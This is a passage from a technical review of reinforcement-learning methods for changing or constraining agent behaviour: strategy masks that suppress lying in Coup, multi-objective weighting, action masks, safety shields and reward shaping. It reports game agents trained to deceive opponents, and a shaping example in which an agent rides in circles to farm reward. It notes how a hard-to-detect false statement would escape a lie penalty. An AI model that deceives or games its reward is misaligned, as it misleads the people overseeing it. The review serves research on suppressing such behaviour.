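where *r*max is the greatest length of the reward vector in any one step. The bound confirms that small changes in the weights are safer than large ones, but it is too loose to be of much practical use. In Coup a win brings 10 and a successful lie 1. With γ at 0.9, changing the weight on Lie from 0 to −1 gives a bound of at least 200. An intermediate step of the proof, which uses only the change in reward, lowers this to 20, still twice the reward for winning.

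### Errors, scale and opponents

Trained networks only approximate the component values. Barreto and colleagues show that if every new total is within ε of its true value, the new policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9. Here ε is the largest error in any state. Training mainly reduces errors in states the agent visits often, and a new mask can send it to states it rarely visited, where the errors may be larger.

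The size of the weights matters too, because a weight multiplies the error in its component as well as the value. If the Win and Lie values are each off by up to 0.1, the totals can be off by up to 0.2 under the mask (1, −1) and 0.4 under (1, −3). With γ at 0.9, the possible loss relative to the old policy rises from 4 to 8. A user who makes the weight on Lie more negative, hoping to be safe, therefore also relies more on the Lie estimates.

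The meaning of a weight also depends on the units of the reward. With the rewards used in Coup, a weight of −1 on Lie penalises each successful lie by a tenth of the value of a win. If the designer had given 2 points for each lie, the same weight would have made the penalty a fifth of a win. Only the proportions between the weights affect the agent's choices, so the masks (1, −3) and (2, −6) produce the same behaviour. The bound above does depend on the overall scale, so anyone using it should rescale the masks before comparing them.

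The theorem requires a fixed environment, which in a game includes the other players. Suppose Left is worth 3 only because opponents expect lies and sometimes challenge an honest move by mistake. If they notice that the agent has become honest, they may stop challenging it, and Left might then be worth only 1.5. The agent would score less than the 2 points the old policy earned, even though its values were exact when it learned them. In one of their Coup tests, Keane and colleagues changed how often the agent met each opponent after a change of mask, but not how those opponents played.

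### Which training weight to choose

Keane and colleagues conjecture that 0 is the best training weight for a behaviour the designer expects to suppress later, though they call this an open question. They reason that an agent trained with a weight of 1 on lying and deployed with a negative weight goes from being rewarded for lies to being punished for them, whereas 0 is a more neutral starting point. Their experiments on suppressing lies used a training weight of 0, and they leave the comparison of different training masks to future work.

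Their reasoning has some support, since a weight of −1 is closer to 0 than to 1. But by the same measure, a designer who already knows the deployment weight will be −1 should train with −1. Training with 0 makes sense mainly when the designer doesn't know what the user will want.

Even then it cannot be best in every task. In the Left/Right example, an agent trained with (1, −2) learns to go right and play honestly, so it stores (4, 0) for Right. It then goes right under both other masks, playing honestly for a score of 4 under (1, −3) and lying for a score of 5 under (1, 0). Both scores are the best possible, whereas the agent trained with (1, 0) makes the best choice only under (1, 0). The ranking reverses if Left is worth (4.5, 0). The agent trained with (1, −2) then goes left under both masks and scores 4.5 instead of the 5 available under (1, 0), while the agent trained with (1, 0) makes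 the best choice under both. The conjecture may still be a sensible default. An agent trained to avoid lies will also see fewer of them, and so will probably estimate their value less accurately.

### Combining several stored policies

A designer who cannot settle on one training mask can train several policies and keep the component values of each. Barreto and colleagues developed this approach for agents whose goals change. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features and learn "successor features", which are component values if the features are reward components. The name comes from an older method that predicts which states will follow the current one.

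Their rule for choosing an action is called generalised policy improvement. With *n* stored policies, the agent computes the new total for every action under every policy and takes the action with the highest total anywhere in the list:

$$\pi'(s)\in\arg\max_a\;\max_{i=1,\ldots,n}\;\vec Q_{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\vec d .$$

If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. The proof is much the same as for one policy, because the highest total in the list is never below what any stored policy would earn from a given state. The resulting policy can also be better than all of the stored policies if different ones are best in different states.

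Suppose the agent in the Left/Right example stores the policies trained with (1, 0) and (1, −2). Under the new mask (1, −3), Right totals 2 with the first policy and 4 with the second, while Left totals 3 with both. The agent therefore goes right, plays honestly and gets the best score. The second policy already plays honestly after going right, so storing it corrects the mistaken assumption about the future.

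Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of 12 targets. The agent trained on only four of them, but its performance on the other eight also improved. In a second test, an agent collected objects in a four-room building while the value of each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. The arm test is better evidence for changing weights after training, because the agent in the four rooms kept learning after each change.

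Storing more policies also creates more chances for error, because the rule picks the highest total and a single policy's overestimate can decide the action. Barreto and colleagues deal with this by continuing to update the estimates that determine the agent's choices, which a user who has stopped training cannot do. They also suggest keeping the list short by adding a policy only when its weights are far enough from those already stored.

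The approach is still in use. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as one of the key methods for handling a new reward without further learning. Most versions, including the one in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assume that the environment does not change.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that assumption. It extends the bound on the loss with terms that grow as the new environment differs more from the old one and are zero when the two are the same. In a grid world where both the rewards and the effects of actions changed, the agent reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method. However, the agent needs a description of the new environment as a mixture of known ones, which a user rarely has for opponents who are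 still adapting.

Amatya, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games*, address opponents directly, in two-player games where the players take turns and nothing is hidden. Their agent assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and it scores each move by the lowest total among the stored policies instead of the highest. This weakens the guarantee. Amatya and colleagues write that the combined policy does no worse than any stored policy, but their inequality compares it only with the worst one. They tested the method on a chase between a robber and a police officer on a 5 × 5 grid, which is very different from Coup, a game with hidden cards and several players.

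### Training with the weights as an input

Another remedy is to give the network the current weights as an input. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who call reward components objectives, train a single agent for a range of weights. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) does this with a Q-network, adding the weight vector to its input. The training target is the same as in masked Q-learning, except that the component values can now differ between masks. In the Left/Right example, the network can learn that Right is worth (5, 1) under (1, 0) and (4, 0) under (1, −3). The agent then accounts for its later honesty and goes right.

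To keep the network from forgetting what it learned under old weights, Abels and colleagues train it on each stored step twice, once with the current weights and once with a randomly chosen earlier set. They also found that experience gathered under one set of weights can be unhelpful for learning another, so they keep a second memory of episodes with varied outcomes. They tested the agent in a mining game in which the prices of two ores and fuel change, and measured regret, the gap between the best possible return and the actual one. When prices changed rarely, the second memory cut the network's regret late in training from 0.184 to 0.068, about the same as the 0.063 from keeping a separate network for each policy. When prices changed constantly, the separate networks didn't have time to learn, and their regret was 0.67, compared with 0.069 for the single network.

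Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, made the training more efficient. When their algorithm computes a target for one set of weights, it also checks whether the values learned for other weights give a better result. This resembles generalised policy improvement but happens during training. They prove that the method converges, and it did at least as well as the network of Abels and colleagues in all four of their test domains. In a task with 64 optimal policies, it scored 0.987 for finding them, against 0.914 for the earlier network. Both methods did worse with 128 optimal policies.

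The weights in this work are usually zero or positive and add up to 1. To penalize lying, a designer therefore has to define a component that gives −1 for each lie and assign it a positive weight. With that component, the mask (1, −3) becomes (0.25, 0.75), which leads to the same choices. A network can't be relied on to respond correctly to weights outside the range it trained on, so the designer must decide before training which weights a user may choose.

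This approach also works with policy-based methods, because the policy network can take the weights as an input. Recent work applies it to humanoid robots. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) describes a single policy that a user steers by changing the weights at test time. *PCHC* (2026) keeps the rewards for the basic task separate from the weights the user controls, which is sensible if users should not be able to change some behaviour.

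An agent that receives the weights may still ignore them. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show that the field's standard measures often fail to distinguish an agent that responds to its weights from one that cannot. They instead ran a policy-based agent under 30 sets of weights and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its reward. In Tetris the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, one objective had a correlation of 0.96 and another −0.66, so raising the second objective's weight tended to lower its reward. The adjustable agent also tended to score lower than an ordinary agent trained for one fixed goal.

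Some failures of this kind come from how designers reuse data. Designers often relabel a finished episode as if the user had asked for the balance of rewards the agent achieved. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that this harmed performance in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment and improved it in only one. The agents learned to follow only a narrow range of weights. Mixing the relabelled weights with the ones originally requested restored performance in 16 of the 19 combinations.

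Agents trained this way come closer to the best policy for each set of weights than a strategy mask can after one round of improvement, but they need more training and a range of weights fixed in advance. Both methods are limited because some compromises between objectives are not the best choice under any fixed weights.

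## The test in the card game Coup

Coup suits a test of strategy masks because its rules define exactly what a lie is. Each player starts with two coins and two face-down cards. The deck has 15 cards, three for each of five roles, and each role has its own powers. For example, the Duke can take three coins, the Captain can steal two from another player, and the Contessa can block an assassination. Players lose their cards during the game, and the last player with a card wins.

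Players may claim any role, and claiming one whose card they don't hold is a lie. Any opponent may challenge the claim. If nobody does, the action goes ahead and the player's cards stay hidden. If someone does, the player must show the claimed card or lose a card, a heavy penalty when everyone starts with two. If the claim was true, the challenger loses a card instead.

Lying can be a good strategy because a player who wrongly challenges a claim loses a card. In a three-player game, exposing a liar helps both opponents, but only the challenger risks a card. *Player Psychology and Decision-Making in the Card Game COUP* (Yang, Shi and Han, 2026) reports on eight recorded games among ten people new to Coup. In the first three rounds, when the players knew little about one another's cards, about 75% of false claims to be the Duke succeeded.

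### Training the agents

Keane and colleagues split the reward into four components. The agent gets 10 on Win for winning the game. It gets 1 on Challenge each time it catches a lie, 1 on Lie each time it gets away with one, and 1 on Bait each time an opponent wrongly challenges its honest claim. A failed lie gets 0 on Lie and counts against the agent only through Win, because losing a card makes winning less likely.

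The agents used a recurrent version of the masked DQN. At each decision, the network receives the agent's own cards, the public position (coins, remaining cards and revealed cards) and the sequence of earlier actions. A recurrent layer processes that sequence one action at a time and keeps a memory of it. The history matters because earlier claims are evidence about hidden cards. For example, a player with two cards who has claimed three different roles may well have lied about one of them.

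Keane and colleagues built a league of opponents, a simplified version of the one DeepMind used for the video game StarCraft II. Every 50,000 episodes, they saved a copy of the learning agent and trained a new opponent from scratch to exploit its weaknesses. They added both to the league, which had 39 members by the later tests. Each agent trained for a million episodes.

The learner faced a copy of itself with probability 0.3. Otherwise it drew an opponent from the league, strongly favoring those that were hard to beat. Each opponent's selection weight was (1 − *w*)⁶, where *w* was the learner's recent win rate in games with that opponent. An opponent with *w* at 20% was almost 17 times as likely to be drawn as one with *w* at 50%.

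### Rewarding lies and rewarding challenges

In the first experiment, Keane and colleagues trained two agents with different masks. The Win-Lie agent had a weight of 1 on Win and Lie and 0 on the other components, while the Win-Challenge agent had a weight of 1 on Win and Challenge. The Win-Lie agent won 30.56% of its three-player games and the Win-Challenge agent won 42.58%.

The two agents played in separate leagues against different opponents, so their results do not establish that challenging is the better strategy. The selection rule also favours opponents that an agent struggles against, so winning a third of the games is not a fair benchmark for either agent.

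A program's performance in Coup can depend heavily on its opponents. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) used 500 simulated games to test a program that advises players when to challenge. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both catching lies and avoiding false accusations, was 0.56 against mostly aggressive opponents and 0.28 against mostly honest ones. The program's rules were the same in both cases.

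The shares of reward are more informative than the win rates, but the published table appears to have its Lie and Challenge headings swapped. As printed, it shows the Win-Lie agent earning more from challenging than from lying, and the Win-Challenge agent earning almost nothing from challenging. But Keane and colleagues write that each agent's two largest sources of reward were the two it had trained on. The table below swaps the two headings, which makes the numbers match that description.

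| | Win-Lie agent | Win-Challenge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 30.56% | 42.58% |
| Reward from Win | 78.22% | 83.72% |
| Reward from Lie | 9.09% | 0.79% |
| Reward from Challenge | 7.41% | 9.10% |
| Reward from Bait | 5.28% | 6.39% |

These shares give a rough idea of how often the agents lied successfully. The Win-Lie agent won 30.56% of its games at 10 points each, or about 3.06 points per game. If that was 78.22% of its reward, it earned about 3.9 points per game in total, including 0.36 from lying. So even the agent trained to lie did so successfully only about once every three games. The same calculation for the Win-Challenge agent gives one successful lie every 25 games.

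Keane and colleagues conclude that the training mask lets a designer create agents with different priorities in a predictable way. The results give this some support, but the mask was not the only cause of the agents' differences. The Win-Challenge agent had a weight of 0 on Lie, so nothing in its mask discouraged lying. But it played against a league that challenged aggressively, and lies seldom work against such opponents. An agent trained on Win alone and each agent's results in the other's league would have been useful comparisons.

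The experiment also does not show whether extra rewards make an agent worse at winning. Huynh offers some evidence from deep Q-networks that learned from recorded games without a strategy mask. With a reward for gaining coins, keeping cards and matching the recorded action, the network averaged −0.29 per episode, compared with 1.04 for a program that imitated the recorded players. Huynh then replaced this with a reward of 1 for each action that matched the eventual winner's. The network then scored highest, with 6.74 against 3.38 for imitation.

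Huynh credits only the change of reward, but the second network also trained for 1,000 episodes instead of 100. A network that copies a past winner's moves also won't necessarily win. The comparison is therefore a fairly weak reason to be wary of extra rewards in Coup, and it doesn't replicate any of the tests of strategy masks.

### Changing the weight on Lie after training

The second experiment tests whether a user can suppress lying without retraining the agent, which makes it the important one for safety. Keane and colleagues trained an agent on Win alone, with a weight of 0 on the other three components. They then recorded its actions over 5,000 games and worked out which actions it would have chosen in the same situations with a different weight on Lie. They report that the weight substantially affected how often the agent lied.

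The paper is not entirely clear about which weights the charts compare. In the text, the baseline is what the agent actually did, with a weight of 0 on Lie, but in the captions it is a weight of 1, compared with 0 in one chart and −1 in the other. The captions are probably right, since the text also places the "unmasked" actions, those with a weight of 1, on the left of each chart.

This matters for the chart with a weight of −1. A user wants to know how much a penalty reduces lying by the agent as trained, so the relevant comparison is between −1 and 0. Comparing −1 with 1 makes the penalty look more effective because it includes lies that the agent would tell only if the mask rewarded them.

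These charts show only single decisions. If the agent had actually played honestly, it would have reached different positions later in the game. So Keane and colleagues also had it play whole games with the new weights. They varied the weight on Lie from −5 to 5 and simulated 5,000 games at each setting.

At a weight of 1, lies made up as much as 70% of the agent's actions. Higher weights produced still more lying, and the win rate fell steadily. With negative weights, lying dropped to near zero and the win rate hardly changed. This is the main evidence that a strategy mask can suppress a behaviour after training with little loss of performance.

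How impressive this result is depends on how often the agent lied at a weight of 0, which Keane and colleagues don't state in their text. Removing nearly all the lies without losing many games would be a considerable achievement if 30% of the agent's actions had been lies, but much less of one if only 3% had been. The 70% rate doesn't settle this, because the new mask was rewarding that agent for lying.

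### Why negative weights cost so little

Keane and colleagues suggest that Coup offers a limited number of good opportunities to lie. With a negative weight, the agent has to change its action only where it would otherwise have lied. With a positive weight, it runs out of good opportunities and starts lying where opponents are more likely to catch it.

The policy improvement theorem leads to a similar conclusion if the estimates are exact and the opponents stay the same. With a weight of −*c* on Lie, the loss on Win is at most *c* times the reduction in lying, which can't exceed the amount of lying under the old policy. With a weight of +*c*, the loss is at most *c* times the increase in lying, and the agent may be able to add far more lies than it could remove. Suppose the old policy gets away with one lie every two games. Ignoring discounting, a weight of −1 can then reduce the Win reward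 by at most 0.5 points per game, or 5 percentage points of the win rate. At −5 the limit is 25 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a loss as small as the one Keane and colleagues found across the negative range.

The size of the rewards probably adds to the asymmetry. At a weight of 5, two successful lies are worth as much as winning the game. So an agent that gives up some wins to lie more often is doing what its mask rewards, even if all its estimates are correct.

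Games between human players give some support to the idea that good opportunities to lie are scarce. Yang and colleagues counted only 34 bluffs in their eight games, and most kinds of bluff succeeded closer to 25% than to 50% of the time. They also found that half the winners bluffed no more than once, and take this as a sign that honest play can be just as effective.

That last inference is doubtful. The games had four or six players, so 34 bluffs come to about one per player per game. Half the winners therefore bluffed more than the average player. Winners also stay in the game longest, so they have the most turns to bluff. Eight games between beginners can't show whether honesty makes players win less often, especially for agents with a million games of practice.

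### Lies that fail

A failed lie adds nothing to the Lie component, so a negative weight on that component can't discourage a lie that is certain to fail. The agent usually has another reason to avoid such a lie, because it loses a card when caught, but that reason doesn't apply if it would lose the game anyway.

Huynh gives the example of a player with one card left who faces an assassination and doesn't hold the Contessa. Playing honestly means certain elimination, so the player may as well claim to have it and hope that nobody challenges.

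Let *q* be the chance that this bluff succeeds, and let *V* be the Win value of surviving. Leaving aside discounting and any later lies, the bluff has a Win value of *qV* and a Lie value of *q*. With a weight of −*c* on Lie, its total is

$$qV-cq=q\,(V-c),$$

while honest play has a total of 0. The agent bluffs whenever *V* is greater than *c*, and the chance of success makes no difference. If surviving gives it a 30% chance of winning, *V* is 3. A weight of −1 then won't prevent the bluff, whether it works one time in twenty or nineteen times in twenty, but a weight of −5 will.

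This weakness doesn't seem to have mattered much in the experiment. Keane and colleagues measured lies as a share of all actions, counting failed lies, and that share fell to near zero, so the agent evidently didn't replace successful lies with unsuccessful ones. But a failed lie carries a severe penalty in Coup, which isn't true in many other settings. If there were no penalty, an agent with this reward component would have little reason to stop trying to lie. Giving the Lie reward for every false claim, successful or not, would avoid the problem and would have been just as easy to program in Coup.

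### Opponents that don't adapt

In the tests of whole games, Keane and colleagues at first kept the opponent priorities from the end of training. The league therefore supplied the opponents that had been hardest for the original agent, which may not have been the hardest for an agent that had stopped lying. To correct for this, they had the agent play 19,500 games with each new mask against randomly drawn opponents and set new priorities from the results. Each game had two opponents and the league had 39 members, so the agent played each member about 1,000 times per mask.

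When they repeated the tests with the new priorities, the agent won less often overall, as expected against harder opponents. The weight on Lie still had a similar effect, which makes it less likely that the first result came from choosing easy opponents.

However, the opponents did not adapt. They had learned to play against agents that could lie, so an honest agent could still benefit from their mistaken challenges. Opponents that adapted would remove this advantage, and they could also infer one of the agent's cards from each claim it made.

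Yang and colleagues observed people adapting in this way, with players who met repeatedly learning which opponents tended to bluff. Keane and colleagues could have tested the effect of such adaptation by training new exploiters against the honest version of the agent, as they had done for its earlier versions. Until someone does so, their finding that honesty reduces the agent's wins only slightly applies just to opponents who haven't noticed that it is honest.

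### Missing comparisons

Each result comes from a single trained agent per mask. Simulating 5,000 games reduces the effect of luck in the cards. At a win rate of about one third, the margin of error is roughly 1.3 percentage points either way. That margin does not include variation from training. Another agent trained with the same training mask but different random starting weights might lie more, or depend more heavily on its lies. Measuring this variation would require repeated training runs.

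Keane and colleagues also don't compare the reweighted agent with one retrained at a weight of −1, which could plan around its own future honesty. They compare the reweighted agent only with itself at other weights, so they can't tell whether changing the weight after training wins far fewer games than retraining would.

Coup is also a good test because the program can check which cards the agent holds and label every lie correctly. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that other applications would be harder. To reduce false statements by a language model, for instance, a designer would have to detect them and then decide how much reward to attach to each. Any false statement the detector missed would add nothing to the Lie component, so it would go unpunished even if that component had a large negative weight.

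Perfect labels also allow a much simpler method. Before each decision, the program could check the agent's cards and remove every claim to a role that the agent doesn't hold. This action mask would eliminate lying without reward components or weights, and it would work on an ordinary DQN trained only to win. Keane and colleagues don't report how many games such an agent would win, so their experiment shows that a strategy mask can suppress lying in Coup, but not that it does so better than an action mask.

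## Removing an action, penalising it, or shaping the reward

An action mask against false claims in Coup would be easy to write, but it works only if the program applies it before the agent chooses an action. The reliable method is to set the score of every removed action to minus infinity. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value then never picks a removed one. An agent that uses a softmax gives each removed action a probability of exactly 0, because the exponential of minus infinity is 0.

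Multiplying the scores by the 0s and 1s of the mask is a mistake, because the agent can still choose a removed action. Take three actions with Q-values of −2, −1 and −3, and a mask that removes the second. Multiplication gives −2, 0 and −3, so the agent picks the removed action, whose score is now the highest. The error is less severe with a softmax. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three scores of 1 and a mask on the third action. Setting the third score to minus infinity gives probabilities of ½, ½ and 0. Multiplying it by 0 gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, and the third action keeps a probability of 1/(2*e* + 1), or about 0.155.

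Multiplying the softmax probabilities by the mask and then dividing the products by their sum gives the same result as setting the logits of the masked actions to minus infinity.

In Q-learning the mask must also cover random exploration and the training target. If the next state has a permitted action worth 4 and a removed action with an estimate of 7, the target has to use the 4. Otherwise the agent learns to seek out states because of an action it can't take. The 7 may also be meaningless, since the agent can't correct its estimate of an action it never tries.

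Programmers often give masked actions a large negative score instead of minus infinity. Huang and Ontañón suggest −100,000,000, which makes the probability practically 0. The choice matters when a mask removes every action in a state. Minus infinity makes the softmax divide 0 by 0, which produces an obvious error, whereas the large negative number gives every action the same score, so the agent picks a forbidden action at random and no error appears. A safety mask therefore needs a fallback action that is always allowed, such as taking a single coin in Coup, which any player may do without claiming a role.

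### Why training still works with a mask

Huang and Ontañón examined how a mask affects the training of a policy-gradient agent, and most later work on action masks builds on their study. In their example, four actions have equal scores, and removing the third gives each of the others a probability of one third. If the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the gradient is +0.67 for the first action's score, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and 0 for the third. Without the mask, the same experience would also have lowered the third action's score.

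The policy gradient theorem, which justifies this kind of training, requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's parameters. Huang and Ontañón prove that a masked policy still meets this condition, because in any given state the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The gradient is therefore correct for the policy with the mask, but the proof doesn't cover how the same network behaves without it.

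They also tried a version that a programmer might write by mistake, in which the agent samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. On their largest map, this version took 49% of the training time to solve the task, while the correct version took 18%, and its policy changed far more abruptly between updates. Oddly, it did best on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross to the other side and gather extra resources.

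### Masks and penalties as the number of actions grows

The usual alternative to a mask is to let the agent try invalid actions and subtract a penalty from its reward when it does. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in the small strategy game described earlier, where the agent earns 1 for gathering a resource and 1 for bringing it home. To act, the agent must first select a unit by its position. A random selection is valid one time in eight on a 4 × 4 map, but only about one time in 290 on a 24 × 24 map.

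Some agents trained with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action, and others trained with a mask on the choice of unit and target. The table gives average returns over four training runs. The last column is for agents that trained with the mask and then played without it.

| Map | With mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
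| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents solved the task on every map, but the penalised agents solved it only on the smallest. There, a penalty of 0.01 gave the full average return of 40, penalties of 0 and 0.1 gave about 30, and a penalty of 1 gave 0, although that agent had found a reward early in training. On the larger maps, most agents with a penalty above 0 learned to avoid almost all invalid moves but gathered almost nothing. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute part of this failure to shared network parameters, because lowering an action's score where it is invalid also lowers it where it would be useful.

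Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with a mask still behave usefully without it, and better than agents trained with penalties. This holds on the three larger maps, but on the smallest the best penalised agent did better. On the largest map, the agents without their mask wasted about 150 of the 200 moves in each game on invalid selections. Such moves only waste time in a game, but if the mask had been the only thing preventing dangerous actions, removing it would be a serious accident.

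The experiment also doesn't test masking an action that could benefit the agent. Selecting an empty square never helps, so the best policy avoids it anyway, and the mask only saves the agent from having to learn this. In Coup, a false claim can win the game, so a mask against lying changes the best available policy. We can't tell from this study how many fewer games the agent would win with such a mask.

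### Masks written from human knowledge

Stappert and colleagues used masks to apply human judgement to three problems from operations research, partly because managers might trust a system more if they could build their own rules into it, though the study didn't test this. They distinguished masks that exclude invalid actions, masks that enforce actions known to be optimal, and masks that keep the agent close to a rule of thumb.

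In the first problem, cars arrive at a car factory's paint shop in a random order of colours, and the agent stores them in a buffer with several lanes and retrieves them to change colour as rarely as possible. One mask forces it to retrieve a car of the current colour whenever it can. Another makes it send a car of the current colour through an empty lane. A third, which Stappert and colleagues could not prove optimal, makes it store each car behind one of the same colour. An agent with all the masks needed about half as many colour changes as one with none when the buffer was largest, but the masks made little difference when it was smallest.

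A mask that enforces an action doesn't lower the best achievable score as long as at least one optimal action remains in every state, because the agent can still follow an optimal plan. A companion paper, *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025), proves that retrieving a car of the current colour is always optimal. Enforcing that action therefore leaves the agent with less to learn without lowering the best score it can reach.

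In the second problem, the agent may switch off a building's air conditioning up to three times a day to keep its electricity use below a limit of 1.24. A day has 96 periods, and the agent learns only at the end of the day whether it has succeeded. Without a mask it never succeeded, even with perfect forecasts. This is probably because an untrained agent chooses on and off with equal probability, so it uses up its three switch-offs in about six periods, long before it can learn when they matter. Stappert and colleagues then added a mask that let the agent switch off only when forecast consumption was above a threshold. The agent still never succeeded with a threshold of 0.6, but with a threshold of 1.2 it succeeded every day if forecasts were perfect, and on 34% of days with the noisiest forecasts.

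This is a striking improvement, but a threshold of 1.2 is very close to the limit, so the mask supplied much of the solution. A comparison with a simple rule that switches off whenever the mask allows it would have been useful.

The third problem shows how a mask can hurt. The agent orders stock for a warehouse and pays 1 per period for each item in storage, plus a further cost for each lost sale. The masks keep its orders either close to or no smaller than those of a standard rule that tops stock up to a fixed level.

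| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Near the rule's order | At least the rule's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The entries are average costs, so lower is better. The masks reduce the average cost by 2% to 5% when a lost sale costs 4, but increase it by 4% to 16% when a lost sale costs 1. The standard rule is close to optimal only when lost sales are expensive, and it orders too much when they are cheap. An agent without a mask can discover this, but a masked agent never gets to try the smaller orders, however long it trains.

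The same risk applies to safety masks. If a designer wrongly removes a harmless action, the agent never tries it, so the designer can't discover the mistake from the agent's experience. Finding it means training or testing without the mask, which may be acceptable in a simulated warehouse but not in a hospital.

### Actions that vary continuously

A mask of 0s and 1s needs a list of actions, but a robot's action may be a set of motor forces, each with any value in a range. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list with a region of permitted actions that depends on the state. The paper gives three ways to adapt the policy so that it produces only actions in that region.

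The ray mask shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre of the permitted region. If *c* is the centre, the agent's proposed action *a* becomes

$$a^{\text{new}}=c+\frac{d_{\text{permitted}}}{d_{\text{all}}}\,(a-c),$$

where the two *d*s are the distances from *c*, in the direction of *a*, to the edge of the permitted region and to the edge of the full range. Say that a steering command runs from −1 to 1 and only 0 to 0.5 is permitted, so the centre is 0.25. A command of 1 becomes 0.5, the edge of the permitted region. A command of 0.4 was already permitted, but it too moves, to 0.3. Unlike an ordinary action mask, a ray mask changes the meaning of every action.

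The generator mask describes the permitted region as a centre plus a combination of fixed directions, and the policy chooses how far to go in each. The distributional mask, which is closest to the discrete method, sets the probability of everything outside the region to zero and samples from what remains, which requires a slow random walk. On a walking robot with six motors, training with it was about 170 times slower than training an ordinary agent, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of that test. Training took 2.7 times as long as for the ordinary agent with the ray mask and 1.6 times as long with the generator mask.

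In a task where the agent moves around an obstacle to reach a goal, an ordinary agent averaged −71, while agents using the three masks averaged between −20 and 19. However, most of this gain can come from just blocking bad actions. When the task was to steady a small drone, an agent whose forbidden actions were replaced with random permitted ones did as well as the masked agents.

The walking robot had a power limit, and exceeding it ended the episode. An ordinary agent learned nothing, since more than 92% of possible actions broke the limit, while an agent using the ray mask reached an average return of about 1,940. When Stolz and colleagues lifted the limit, the ordinary agent earned a slightly higher return than the masked agent, but it exceeded the original limit almost all the time.

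All three methods require the permitted actions to form a convex region, meaning one without gaps or dents. They can't handle a car that may pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not drive straight on, because its permitted steering angles form two separate regions. The designer also has to compute the region for each state, which usually requires a model of how the system moves if the mask is meant to ensure safety.

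### Shields: masks computed from a model

Safety masks are hard to write by hand because an action that is harmless now can make an accident unavoidable later. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the mask, which they call a shield, from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment.

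The computation treats safety as a game. In each round the environment makes any move the model allows, and the agent replies with an action. The agent loses if it breaks the safety rule. An algorithm finds all the positions from which the agent can keep the safety rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits an action only if every position it could lead to is one of these.

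Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. A mask that checked only the next second would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, since the level could reach only 99. But the tank could overflow during the two more seconds that the valve would have to stay open. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could raise the level from 94 litres to the limit.

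A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, which is an action mask, or it can replace the agent's choice when that choice is unsafe. The second arrangement works with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that in this arrangement the shield must stay on after training. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, training gives it no incentive to stop proposing unsafe ones. Penalising unsafe proposals may reduce them, but doesn't guarantee that they will stop.

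In tests on small grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank, shielded agents never broke the safety rules and did at least as well as unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest score.

The guarantee depends entirely on the model. If water can flow in at 3 litres a second and the model doesn't account for this, the tank may overflow even though the shield works as designed. The shield also forbids any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. If every action carries some small risk, no shield exists. A shield against lying would need a formal definition of a lie that the program can check before the agent speaks.

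### Shaping the reward without changing the best policy

Reward shaping means adding terms to the training reward to change how or what the agent learns. Designers mostly use it to speed up learning when the real reward comes late, but it can produce unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

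Klassen shows why with a row of positions leading to a goal, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and each step gives −1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Going back and forth then gives 1 per round trip, so without discounting an agent can collect more reward by never reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might estimate how close it is to the goal. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns the extra reward

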